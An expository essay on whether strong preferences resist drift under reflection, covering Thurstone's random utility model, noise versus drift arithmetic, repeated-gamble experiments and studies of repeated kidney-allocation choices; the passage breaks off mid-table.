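# Do strong preferences stay stable under reflection while weak ones drift?

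## Preference margins and what would count as a stable preference

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee, a safe job above a risky one, or giving a kidney to a younger patient above giving it to an older one. Psychologists and economists have known for about a century that people report such rankings inconsistently. People sometimes answer the same question differently the second time, and they may change their minds permanently when it is reworded or after a week of argument. Yet someone who can't decide between two breakfasts each morning may never have wavered about torture.

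The *preference margin* is how much more a person values one option than another. A natural hypothesis is that preferences with large margins stay stable under reflection while those with small margins drift. This matters to anyone who has to decide how far to trust a recorded preference, such as a doctor with a patient's ten-year-old treatment instructions, a government with an opinion poll, or the designer of an AI system that infers what people value and acts on the inference. If the hypothesis holds, the designer might treat strong preferences as nearly fixed and weak ones as open to trade-offs.

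Answers vary because of both noise and drift. *Noise* is variation that leaves the underlying preference unchanged, such as the effect of a lapse of attention or a passing mood. *Drift* is lasting change in the preference itself. In the standard model of choice, large margins automatically resist noise, so part of the hypothesis is close to true by construction. This is easy to mistake for resistance to drift, which has to be tested empirically.

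### From handwriting samples to a model of choice

The model goes back to 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He observed that a person who repeatedly compares the same two things, such as lifted weights, shades of grey or specimens of handwriting, does not always reach the same verdict. He concluded that the impression each thing makes fluctuates around a most common value, and that the person picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. The further apart the two typical impressions are, the less often a fluctuation reverses their order. Thurstone meant the law to also cover matters of value, including opinions on disputed public issues.

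In modern notation, let u(A) and u(B) be the values a person places on two options, and let Δ = u(A) − u(B) be the margin. The person chooses A whenever Δ plus a random error is positive. If the error follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

P(A) = Φ(Δ/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. This is a *random utility model*. The σ in it belongs to the comparison and not to either option alone. If the impressions of A and B have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and a correlation r, then σ² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B. Thurstone had a homely illustration of the correlation: a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, and the two errors partly cancel.

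In 1959, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached a very similar curve by another route. He gave each option a positive weight v and made the chance of choosing A over B equal to v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)). If v is the exponential of u, this is a logistic curve in Δ, which in practice is hard to tell from the normal one. The economist Daniel McFadden later applied the idea to markets. McFadden (2000) recounts in *Economic Choices*, his Nobel lecture, that before the 1960s economists who applied their theory to data usually treated a whole market as one representative agent. He wanted to predict choices between separate alternatives, and he recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to build practical statistical models of them.

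McFadden's version concerns tastes that differ between people, whereas Thurstone's law applies primarily to one observer who judges the same pair many times. If 84% of a group choose A, that can mean that every member chooses A with probability 0.84, in which case many will switch when they answer again. It can also mean that 84% always choose A and the rest never do, in which case nobody will switch. The group's share alone therefore doesn't show how many people will change their answers. Thurstone himself allowed the law to be applied to a group only where prejudices for or against particular features do not split the group, and on moral and political questions they very often do.

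*Beyond choice* (Butler, Isoni and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the curve for a single person with a case from a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee. One man was offered a bet with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize, which varied from 7 to 16 cents. He was offered the bet 14 times at each prize. He always refused at 7 cents and always accepted at 16, but from 9 to 12 cents he sometimes accepted and sometimes refused the same bet. Mosteller and Nogee put his point of indifference at 10.6 cents. His acceptance rate rose gradually around that point, whereas a strict ranking would have produced a sudden switch.

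### Noise and drift in numbers

Now suppose that a person answers the same question twice and that the two errors are independent. If p is the chance of choosing A each time, both answers are A with probability p² and both are B with probability (1 − p)². *Test-retest agreement*, the probability that the two answers match, is therefore p² + (1 − p)². Its minimum is 0.5, which occurs when p = 0.5, as it would if the person tossed a fair coin each time.

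Take three margins, in units of σ: 0.25, 1 and 2. The chances of choosing A are about 0.60, 0.84 and 0.98, and the agreement between two answers is about 0.52, 0.73 and 0.96. So a person with the smallest of these margins looks almost random, and one with the largest looks very firm, although neither has changed their mind about anything. This is the part of the hypothesis that the model builds in. (People who remember their first answer may simply repeat it, which pushes agreement above these figures.)

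Modelling drift requires a separate assumption, the simplest of which is a random walk. Each year the margin moves up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5σ. If the steps are independent, the standard deviation of the accumulated drift grows with the square root of time, so after four years it is 0.5σ × √4 = σ. The underlying preference then favours B if drift has carried the margin below zero, which has probability Φ(−Δ/σ), or about 0.40, 0.16 and 0.02 for the three margins. These probabilities exclude cases where the margin crossed zero and came back within the four years.

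The hypothesis looks strong under this assumption only because every margin is subject to the same amount of yearly drift, which is less likely to reverse a larger margin. If drift instead grows in proportion to the margin, each preference might move every year by a random amount with a standard deviation of half its starting margin. After four years, the accumulated drift would have a standard deviation equal to the starting margin, and the chance of reversal would be Φ(−1), or 0.16, whatever the size of the margin.

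There are arguments for and against proportional drift. A strong preference may depend on a single belief or loyalty, and losing it can eliminate the whole margin. If a politician turns out to be corrupt, an ardent supporter's preference can fall further than a lukewarm supporter's. On the other hand, people think more about what they care about, and they tend to gather friends and habits that keep those preferences stable. Psychologists who study *attitude strength*, meaning properties such as certainty and importance that supposedly make an attitude durable, in effect favor the second argument. The random utility model is compatible with either.

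Retest data can also mislead, because noise and drift both affect the agreement between two answers given four years apart. The following figures combine the two effects.

| Margin (Δ/σ) | Agreement with no drift | Equal drift: chance of reversal | Equal drift: agreement after four years | Proportional drift: chance of reversal | Proportional drift: agreement after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
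| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Under proportional drift, all three preferences are equally likely to have reversed, yet agreement still rises from 0.52 for the weakest to 0.80 for the strongest. A researcher who had only those agreement rates would wrongly conclude that strong preferences last longer. Under equal drift, the weakest preference has a 40% chance of reversal, but its agreement rate falls by less than a percentage point because it was already barely above chance. Neither high agreement on strong preferences nor steady, low agreement on weak ones is therefore good evidence of stability. To separate drift from noise, a study needs several answers from each sitting. Disagreement within a sitting measures the noise, and any additional disagreement between sittings is drift.

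### What a choice share leaves open

The arithmetic above expresses the margin as Δ/σ because we can estimate only that ratio from choices. If a person's values and errors all doubled, every choice probability would stay the same. A large estimated margin may therefore mean that the person feels strongly, or only that the comparison has little noise.

Thurstone knew that unequal differences can produce equal choice shares. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he considers three specimens, A, B and C. The perceived excellence of B fluctuates 1.5 times as much as that of A, and the perceived excellence of C fluctuates 1.5 times as much as that of B. He places B above A by one standard deviation of A's fluctuation, and C above B by one standard deviation of B's. The gap between B and C is therefore 1.5 times the gap between A and B, but judges would prefer B to A and C to B equally often,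 71% of the time.

Thurstone called the spread of impressions that an item produces its "discriminal dispersion", and he expected ambiguous items to have a large one. He later wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that it was useful for expressing how ambiguous or how stable an item is for the person who judges it. He therefore linked stability to this spread, σ, whereas the hypothesis about strong preferences links it to the preference margin, Δ.

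People may choose one option almost every time and still be willing to give it up for very little. Butler and colleagues asked 138 people to choose between pairs of lotteries and mark how much better the chosen one seemed. In some pairs one lottery was clearly better, such as a 15% chance of £16 against a 15% chance of £15. When the display made the advantage easy to see, people picked the worse lottery only 27 times in 1,104, a very large margin if measured by choice frequency. Yet a 15% chance of an extra pound is worth about 15 pence on average, so anyone who cares mainly about expected winnings would switch to the worse lottery for 20 pence. A system that treated near-unanimous choice as a sign of deep commitment would protect this preference and might sacrifice a painful, closely balanced one that mattered much more.

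A choice share can also reflect a fixed rule applied in changing circumstances, rather than strong feeling or noise. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine an academic adviser who lets a student propose two meeting places and then chooses one. She picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times out of 30. On a random utility reading, her margins are small, about 0.43, and form a cycle. Yet each choice is decisive, because she always picks the place closer to where she is teaching that day, and she teaches in a different building on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. If the student repeated a question on the same weekday, she would always give the same answer, but if each day were drawn at random from those three, her answers would agree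 only 56% of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues draw a general model from this, in which people pass through different states of mind, each with its own consistent ranking. The probability of choosing A is then the share of time spent in states that favour A. They also find it unsatisfying to dismiss choices as error when a person splits them almost evenly. This objection matters here because a preference that looks weak on average may be several strong ones that vary with circumstances. It would then be a mistake to treat the person as nearly indifferent instead of finding out which circumstances the preference depends on.

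### Three ways to measure a margin

The most direct measure is choice frequency. A researcher asks a person to choose between A and B many times and converts the share of A choices into Δ/σ. It requires many answers. Thurstone acknowledges in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that his law ideally applies to one observer who judges every pair several hundred times, and people won't answer a question about abortion that often. The method is also least precise for strong preferences, where testing the hypothesis most requires precision. When the share is near 100%, a large change in the margin changes the share very little. For a given number of answers, the standard error of the estimated margin is therefore about three times as large at a share of 99% as at 55%, and the estimate is infinite if the person chooses A every time.

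Fitted utility differences need less data from each pair. A researcher collects choices across many different pairs, fits values for the options or their features, and uses the fit to compute the margin for any pair, including pairs the person never saw. This requires assumptions, usually including that σ is the same for every pair. Butler and colleagues found reason to doubt that σ is constant. One group compared two bets, a 25% chance of £40 and a 90% chance of £10, first with a sure £8 and then with a sure £4. On average, the 25% bet did better against £8, but the 90% bet did better against £4, by nearly a full category on an eight-point scale. If values were fixed and noise were constant, changing the sure amount should not change which bet does better. The 90% bet is more like a sure sum, and people's judgments of it changed much more with the size of that sum. Fitted margins also need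 an *out-of-sample test*, in which researchers estimate the margins from one set of choices and test them on another, because a model tends to match the choices it was fitted to even if it is wrong.

Researchers can also ask people how strong their preference is. In the lottery experiment, people dragged a slider towards the option they chose, and the caption changed from "slightly better" to "very much better" as they moved it. Stated strength rose, as expected, when the researchers improved one lottery and left the other unchanged. It also differed in the expected direction between two groups who saw different versions. Unlike choice frequency, a rating can in principle distinguish a small, obvious advantage from a large one.

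It is less clear whether people use the scale that way. Of the 1,359 ratings at the very end of the scale, 883 came from pairs in which one lottery was indisputably better, and 12 of 68 people rated a 15% chance of £16 "very much better" than a 15% chance of £15. Butler and colleagues suspect that some of them were reporting their confidence that they had chosen correctly. Strength is roughly Δ and confidence roughly Δ/σ, but in later experiments the same researchers found the two highly correlated. Ratings are also noisy, so the researchers presented most pairs at least twice and averaged the ratings. In all eight comparisons they could make, repeated ratings differed more when the advantage was large than when it was small. If noise grows with the margin, a large margin gives less protection than a constant σ would suggest.

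### Why extreme answers move back

When a measure of the margin is noisy, preferences that were rated strong tend to look weaker on a second rating, even if they haven't changed. This is called *regression to the mean*. Suppose a person's true margins on many questions spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each rating adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Some of the questions the person rated at 2 have a true margin of 2, but more have a smaller margin and an error that raised the rating, because smaller margins are more common. The true margins of these questions average 1, so a second rating will also average 1, half the first, without any drift in the preferences.

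By contrast, questions that the person first rated at exactly zero will get a second rating of about 1 above or below zero. A careless analyst would wrongly conclude that strong preferences had weakened and that the person had formed preferences where they were once indifferent.

Choices produce the same effect. If a person chooses A with probability 0.84, the chance of five A answers in a row is 0.42, so a researcher who selects "unanimous" questions will include many like this. The person will still choose B on the sixth answer about one time in six. In principle, researchers can easily avoid this problem by using one batch of answers to sort preferences into strong and weak, and a fresh batch as the baseline for measuring change. They cannot do this in studies with only two answers per person, and some of the people in those studies may have no real opinion to measure.

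### Time, framing and reflection

What counts as a stable preference depends on how it is challenged. In the mildest challenge, the researcher waits and asks again, without trying to persuade anyone. The preference is stable in this sense if the researcher finds little drift after allowing for noise.

A *framing effect* is a change of answer caused by wording, order or context that does not alter what the person is choosing. Here too, the shape of the curve alone can make strong preferences look more stable. If a certain wording lowers every margin by 0.5, the share choosing A falls from 0.60 to 0.40 at the smallest of the three margins above, from 0.84 to 0.69 at the middle one, and from 0.98 to 0.93 at the largest. The share changes most at the smallest margin, even though all three margins fall by the same amount. To show that strong preferences resist framing beyond this effect of the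 curve, a study would have to find that the wording shifts their margins less.

*Reflection* means reconsidering a preference with more time, information or arguments, or while aware of one's own inconsistencies. Unlike with the other challenges, a change under reflection may be an improvement. Someone who drops a preference on learning that it rested on a false belief has not failed a test of stability in the way that someone whose preference flips with the order of the options has. Survival is not always a good sign either, since people can keep a preference intact by declining to think about it. An argument may also affect some margins more than others. A good argument addresses the reason behind a preference, so a large margin does not protect a preference that has only that one reason.

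The idea that firmness and stability belong together has an early philosophical parallel in Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). Rawls looked for moral principles that would reproduce the "considered judgments" of competent people, meaning people who are reasonable, informed, and able to imagine the interests of others. Among his conditions for such judgments, the person judging must know the facts, have heard the parties, and have nothing to gain or fear from the result. Two further conditions bear directly on margins. The person must feel certain of the judgment, a feeling Rawls called certitude and distinguished from proof. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.

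Rawls listed certitude and stability as separate requirements, for different reasons. He required certitude because judgments that people feel to be correct are more useful to study than ones that seem confused even to those who make them. He required stability because it is unreasonable to have confidence in a judgment when competent people disagree about it. If he had thought that feeling certain guaranteed stability, the second requirement would have been largely redundant, at least for one person over time. His stability is also broader than the kind at issue here, since it has to hold across judges as well as across occasions.

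On Rawls's account, reflection can overturn even a judgment that passes both tests. He observed that competent people often blame others for character traits that those people could not have changed by choice. When shown the principle that nobody deserves moral condemnation for such traits, they frequently decide that the principle is right and their judgment was wrong. Rawls counted it in a principle's favour if it could change people's judgments in this way. He thought it desirable, but not essential, to find out afterwards what had led to the discarded judgment, such as a factual mistake or a narrow bias.

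## Repeated choices between gambles

Economists have mostly used small gambles to test whether people choose more consistently when they prefer one option by a wider margin, because they can ask about the same gamble many times in an hour and pay real money for the answers. Mosteller and Nogee drew the first curves of this relationship in 1951, from games of poker dice. As a bet's estimated utility rose above that of passing, people accepted it more often, along a smooth S-shaped curve. One player wavered over prizes of 9 to 12 cents. Both men recognised that the curves illustrated the relationship without testing it. They had chosen which players to show, and had worked out each player's utilities from the bets he accepted about half the time, which guaranteed an acceptance rate of 50% at a utility difference of zero.

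Later studies have a similar problem if they fit a random utility model and then plot the same choices against the fitted utilities, because the model already assumes the pattern being tested.

### Testing the curve on fresh choices

A later betting experiment with 93 university students avoided the problem. In each of 170 rounds, a student saw one card from a red deck and two from a black deck, each deck numbered 1 to 10. The student could pay 10 cents to bet that the next black card would beat the red one, or could pass. If the red card is an 8 and the two black cards are a 2 and a 4, only the 9 and the 10 win among the eight black cards left. The chance of winning is therefore one in four, and a prize of 40 cents would make the bet fair. If the prize is 24 cents, anyone who dislikes risk should pass, but someone who enjoys it might reasonably bet.

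The experimenters estimated each student's attitude to risk from the odd-numbered rounds and used it to calculate how much better betting or passing was for that student in each even-numbered round. Then they did the reverse. They counted a choice as an error if the student took the option with the lower estimated utility. Students made errors in 27% of rounds on average, and individual rates ran from 10% to 44%. The error rate was about 50% when the two options were nearly equal in utility, and it fell gradually to almost zero at the largest differences. This is good evidence that larger differences in utility predict more consistent choices, because the experimenters never used a choice to estimate the utilities they judged it against.

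The results depended on calculating the margin from each student's own utilities. When the experimenters used expected winnings instead, choices contradicted the measure 36% of the time, and betting no longer rose steadily with it. Most students were only mildly averse to risk, but that was enough to change which bets were close for them. The experimenters also checked whether people were simply misreading numbers, since it takes longer to see that 6 is larger than 5 than that 9 is larger than 2. After accounting for utility, they found that the numerical difference between the cards shown had no reliable effect on choices.

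Response times support the same conclusion. Students took about two seconds per decision, and they were slowest when the options were nearly equal in utility. The experimenters had not used response times to estimate the utilities, so the fitting procedure could not have produced this pattern. Response times might also show differences in preference strength that choice frequencies miss, since someone who always picks the same option from each of two pairs may still pick it faster in one.

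To see what happens without the split between odd and even rounds, the experimenters also simulated 93 bettors who decided every round by tossing a fair coin, and so had no preferences. When they fitted utilities to all of these choices and plotted the same choices against those utilities, they got a regular S-shaped curve. The curve disappeared when they fitted utilities to one half of the choices and plotted the other half.

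The false curve appears because coin tosses rarely split evenly. An imaginary bettor who decides by coin toss may happen to accept more long shots than safe bets. The model fitted to his choices then includes a taste for long shots, which makes his chance acceptances look like firm preferences.

### Switching on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, argued that many people deliberately change their answer when a question is repeated, whereas this section has so far treated such changes as errors. They asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between lotteries that paid in tokens worth 5 cents each. In the "hard" pairs, neither lottery was clearly better. In one such pair, one lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances, and the other paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. In the "easy" pairs, one lottery was clearly better, such as a sure 85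 tokens against an equal chance of 12, 14, 16 or 96. Students first answered each pair several times, scattered among other questions. Later they answered the same question three times in a row, knowing in advance that it would be repeated.

When the repetitions were scattered, 90% of the students changed an answer at least once. When they came in a row, 71% still did, almost always on hard pairs. A passing mood probably doesn't explain this, since moods rarely change within seconds. When a hard question was repeated in a row, students took a median of 7 seconds to answer it the first time and only 2 seconds for each repeat, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. They seem to have planned their answers when they first saw the question. Since these quick answers were to close questions, speed is an unreliable sign of a large margin once people have seen the question. Of 52 switchers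 whose explanations two coders classified the same way, 41 had switched on purpose, and most of those who gave reasons mentioned hedging or the riskiness of the options. One student wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try".

Hedging makes some sense here because the experimenters paid for only one decision, drawn at random. A student who chose A twice and B once in effect had a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. In standard expected utility theory, such a mixture is never better than the better of its two parts. Agranov and Ortoleva prefer a model in which a person has several utility functions and judges each option by the least favourable one. If A scores badly on one function and B on another, a mixture may score tolerably on both. The person would then want an even split between A and B, and it would be wrong to interpret that split as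 a slight preference obscured by random error.

People also switch when the stakes are higher and when the choice does not involve lotteries. Half of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology switched when the stakes were ten times higher. So did 42% of 57 students who chose between $13 for everyone in a group of three and a split of $17 for themselves, $27 for one stranger and $1 for another. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model could still explain their results if people draw a fresh error for every answer, even to a question they have just seen. But they also reported that differences in utility predicted little about who switched after accounting for whether a pair was hard or easy. If that is right, the size of the difference matters much less than the betting experiment suggests.

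In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) attribute this last result to how the pairs were selected. The expected values differ by at least 15 tokens in every easy pair and by at most 7.25 in every hard one. Agranov and Ortoleva had used a pilot experiment to help design hard pairs that divided people evenly and took them a long time to decide, both usual signs of a small margin. The labels "hard" and "easy" therefore carry much the same information as the utility difference, and a regression that includes both cannot cleanly separate their effects.

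Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of gambles, 30 of them new, and repeated each pair four times at scattered points. They estimated the students' utilities from 20 other pairs. Students changed their choice at least once in 50% of cases for the hard pairs, 16% for the new pairs and 1.5% for the easy ones. Students' choices were more consistent on pairs with a larger average utility difference (the correlation across the 37 pairs was 0.71).

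The utility difference is a much weaker predictor for a particular person and pair, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in consistency across all individual cases. On the seven pairs taken from the earlier study, it accounted for 8%, and adding the labels for the type of pair raised this to 25%. The labels may measure the margin better, since they reflect how people answered in the pilot, whereas the utilities come from a single estimate of each student's attitude to risk. Even so, a fitted margin seems to predict which questions make people waver much better than it predicts which of one person's answers will change.

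The Zurich students were then allowed to mix the two lotteries in each pair by choosing one of five urns, which gave the first lottery a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance. If they had switched earlier to create a mixture they preferred, their four earlier answers should have been in proportions similar to the mixture they now chose. They chose a mixture in 945 cases, but the proportions matched exactly in only 15% of them, and in 581 of them the student had earlier picked the same lottery all four times. Some mismatches would be expected, because a student who aims for 75% and leaves each answer to chance will pick the first lottery exactly three times out of four only 42% of the time. But if all the students had answered by chance in this way, using the mixtures they later chose, about 41% of the cases should have matched.

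Two online experiments measured how much people wanted a coin to decide for them. In the first, 225 participants could choose either lottery or a free coin flip. Halving all the payoffs, which should bring the options closer in value, raised the share of coin flips from 4.7% to 5.5%. In the second, 221 participants chose the coin 12% of the time when it was free and about 4% of the time when it cost between 10 and 50 pence, and 165 of them never paid for it. When there was no coin, they gave mixed answers to repeated choices in 32% of cases. Their reluctance to pay for the coin is weaker evidence against deliberate switching than it looks, because anyone who wants to mix can alternate answers for free.

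Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did not rerun the condition in which people answer the same question three times in a row, and they accept that it shows a real taste for mixing when the opportunity is obvious. Noise explains most of the switching between scattered repetitions reasonably well, but some people switch on purpose, especially when the options are close. A researcher who sees only that someone's answers were split can't tell whether the cause was noise or deliberate switching.

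One of the Zurich pairs is also an exception to the rule that small margins produce inconsistency. It offered a sure 103 tokens against a sure 98. The difference in utility was about as small as in the hard pairs, but only 4 of 103 students gave mixed answers. As with the lottery prizes of £16 and £15, the better option was obvious. An alternative model accounts for this by placing the randomness in the person's attitude to risk instead of in the value of each option, so 103 tokens are better than 98 however that attitude fluctuates.

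### When attractions conflict

In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeated the design of Agranov and Ortoleva with 109 students in Rome and different lotteries. Students departed from their first answer 34% of the time on easy pairs and 38% on hard ones when repetitions were scattered, and 20% and 27% when repetitions came in a row. Manghi and colleagues attribute the switching to another cause, conflict between features that attract attention. In one pair, the first lottery has a 75% chance of paying 10 and a 25% chance of paying 30. The second has a 50% chance of paying 30 but a 37.5% chance of paying nothing. People may prefer the second when they think about the top prize and the first when they think about leaving with nothing.

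They present this as an alternative to the view that people switch because the options are close in value, but their results are less clear-cut. The difference in expected value had no detectable effect on switching in their first analysis, but larger differences went with significantly less switching in the two analyses that took account of conflict. In their formal model, people also randomize when opposing features cancel out and leave a small overall margin, so conflict is one cause of a small margin. The evidence for conflict's effect comes from only seven pairs of lotteries, and the easy and hard pairs were not very different. In the pilot, 71% of people chose the same lottery in one easy pair and 68% did in one hard pair.

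The idea of conflict is still useful, because a small margin can be the difference between two large considerations. Someone torn between a big prize and the fear of getting nothing differs from someone who barely cares which lottery they get, even if both choose A 55% of the time. If the first person cared a little less about either consideration, the margin could change a lot.

### Practice makes choices more consistent

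People's answers also become more consistent as they repeat the same choices. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, analysed answers from 155 people who saw 47 questions four times each, and from another 28 who saw 72 questions twelve times each over three days in one week. Any two of a person's answers to the same question matched 81% of the time in the first experiment and 76% in the second, and matches became more common in later rounds. Repeating the questions in the same order made no difference.

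However, people did not become better at maximizing their expected winnings, and in the first experiment they became worse. Spicer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people turned increasingly to cautious rules, such as avoiding the option with the worst possible outcome, though tired participants might also fall back on simple rules. If this suggestion is right, people's preferences were changing while their answers became more consistent, so growing consistency does not prove that a preference has stayed the same.

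Another possible sign of drift was that two answers to the same question were less likely to match the further apart they were. In the longer experiment, each additional round between them lowered the odds of a match by about 4%. If errors were independent and preferences fixed, the distance should not matter. But people may have remembered their recent answers and repeated them, and comparisons between days showed no additional loss of agreement. The analysis also assumed that distance had the same effect on every question, so it can't show whether clear preferences changed less than close ones.

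*Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) reports a similar increase in consistency among 308 people in Britain and Germany. Participants chose from 15 sets of two to four lotteries and saw each set five times, without learning the lotteries' outcomes. They could postpone a choice for a small fee. In the last round, 57.5% made choices that all fitted a single strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first.

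Some of the remaining switches may have reflected indifference rather than mistakes or hedging. When someone picks A on some occasions and B on others, Dohmen and Gerasimou consider whether that person is indifferent between them. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that this reading could make indifference appear everywhere. To guard against that, Dohmen and Gerasimou require these ties to fit the person's choices from all the other sets. About a quarter of the participants passed this test over all 75 decisions, and about half of those had at least one tie.

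Practice also makes margins harder to measure. Choices reveal only Δ/σ, the margin relative to the noise, so if repetition reduces the noise, the estimated margin grows even though the person values the options exactly as before. The same preference may therefore look stronger at the end of an hour of choices than in the first ten minutes.

### An hour of small gambles

Most of these experiments lasted between 12 and 80 minutes, which is too short to reveal much drift. In the earlier random-walk example, a margin moves by about 0.5σ in a year. In an hour it would typically move by about 0.005σ, which changes the chance of choosing A by at most 0.2 percentage points. Even in a week, the typical change would be under three points. Margins may move faster while people are learning an unfamiliar task, as the shift towards cautious rules suggests, but that is a poor guide to how preferences held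 for years change.

Choices between gambles also differ from most preferences that people might want to protect. Little more than a few pounds or dollars depended on them, and the participants heard no arguments, learned no new facts and did not have their contradictions pointed out. A view about who should receive a kidney may rest on beliefs that somebody can challenge, but a preference for 85 guaranteed tokens hardly does. A single session can show how often people contradict themselves at each margin when they have had almost no time to change their minds. Researchers who question people again after weeks or years need to measure this baseline for their own questions.

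## Moral choices about kidney patients, repeated over two weeks

People expect moral views to be steadier than tastes. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) observe in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who condemns capital punishment one day and accepts it the next, for no reason, seems inconsistent. Choices about who should receive a kidney are a good test of that expectation. Far more patients need kidneys than donors can supply, so choosing one patient leaves another waiting and perhaps dying. The choices are also easy to repeat, because researchers can describe each patient by a few features. Much of this research comes from a group centred on Duke and Carnegie Mellon that studies how AI tools might allocate organs in line with people's values. The group worries that such tools usually learn those values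 from a single survey.

### The same patients in ten sessions

For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues recruited 30 people online for one study and 82 for a second, and asked them to complete ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers varied the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. Many participants dropped out, and the results cover the 19 and 52 people who answered at least half of the questions.

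In the second study, three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life compared with 10 for the second, had an elderly dependent, could work 30 hours a week while the second could not work, and was less obese. The other three pairs were contested. In one, the first patient had waited five years and had an elderly dependent, but would gain only 10 years of life. The second had waited three years and had no dependents, but would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours.

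Boerstler and colleagues scored each person on each repeated pair by the share of answers that matched that person's more frequent choice. Someone who chose the same patient 16 times out of 20 would score 80%. The score can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered by tossing a coin would average 59%, because 20 tosses rarely split evenly and the more frequent side comes up about 11.8 times on average. With only ten presentations, as in the first study, the coin tosser would average 62%.

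On average, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on the obvious pairs and 86 to 88% of the time on the contested ones. For someone who attended every session, the contested score is about two-thirds of the way from what coin tossing would produce to perfect consistency. A person who gives their usual answer with probability 0.86 has a margin of about 1.1σ, and any two of their answers will match 76% of the time. People varied widely, though. On one contested pair, 20 people chose the same patient every time, while 4 gave their usual answer less than 60% of the time.

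A pair counted as contested if participants disagreed with one another about it, even if none of them found it close. Of the answers to the contested pair described above, 53% favoured the first patient, but people gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. The nearly even split therefore came mostly from disagreement between people.

Carelessness explains little of the instability. After each choice in the second study, participants had to confirm in a window who would get the kidney, and they went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time. On the contested pairs, they also took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on the pair above). The number of differences between patients did not matter much either, since one obvious pair differed on all five features and choices on it were still 99% stable.

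Boerstler and colleagues found better support for the idea that people waver when a choice is close. They estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, used the weights to calculate a priority score for each patient, and measured the gap between the scores of the two patients in a pair. On the contested pairs, larger gaps went with more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). However, they fitted the weights to all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs (about a fifth of the total in the second study), so part of the correlation results from the fitting method.

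### Margins estimated from other patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) removed this circularity in a much larger study. They invited people to five sessions, again with 60 pairs each, and analysed the 404 who completed at least three. The sessions were about two days apart on average. Eight features described each patient, including child dependents, past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of these, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In the remaining four, the features split evenly, two against two or four against four.

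On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most stable when seven features favored the same patient. Someone who came to three sessions saw each repeated pair six times, and by tossing a coin would have departed from their usual answer 34% of the time on average. That chance rate is lower when a pair is shown fewer times.

To measure how hard a choice was for a particular person, Keswani and colleagues calculated

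difficulty(A, B) = −|Σ β_F (A_F − B_F)|,

where β_F is the weight the person gives to feature F, and A_F and B_F are the two patients' values on it. The sum inside the bars is the logarithm of the person's odds of choosing A over B. It is the logistic version of Δ/σ, so "difficulty" is the size of the preference margin with the sign reversed. A difficulty of 0 means that the person is equally likely to choose either patient, and a difficulty of −3 means that they choose the favoured one about 95% of the time. The researchers fitted the weights only to pairs that were not repeated, about 140 of them for someone who attended three sessions. This makes it an out-of-sample test, like the split between odd and even rounds in the betting experiment.

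Stability scores were about 4 percentage points higher for each additional unit of margin, after accounting for response time and for how many features the person seemed to use. The relationship also held for each of the six repeated pairs separately. As with small gambles, people making hypothetical life-and-death choices contradicted themselves most when their other choices implied little preference either way.

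The test does not show that a large margin in one session predicts a stable preference in later ones, because Keswani and colleagues estimated each person's weights from all of that person's sessions together. Suppose someone cared mostly about dependents in the first session and mostly about life expectancy in the last. A single set of weights would average the two outlooks, so the estimated margin would be small for a patient pair on which they conflict. The change of outlook would then have caused both the small margin and the unstable answers. A stricter test would estimate margins from the first session alone and check which preferences lasted until the fifth.

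### Changed answers and changed rules

Someone may answer a repeated question differently without changing how they decide. To look for changes in how people decide, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. They then corrected the agreement for chance. For example, if two models agree on 80% of pairs but would agree on 50% by chance, the corrected score is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.6. They called this corrected score *model stability* and the score for repeated pairs *response stability*.

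The two measures were closely related (a correlation of 0.65). Dividing people at the median of each gave four groups of unequal size.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models across sessions | People | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Rely increasingly on the most important feature |
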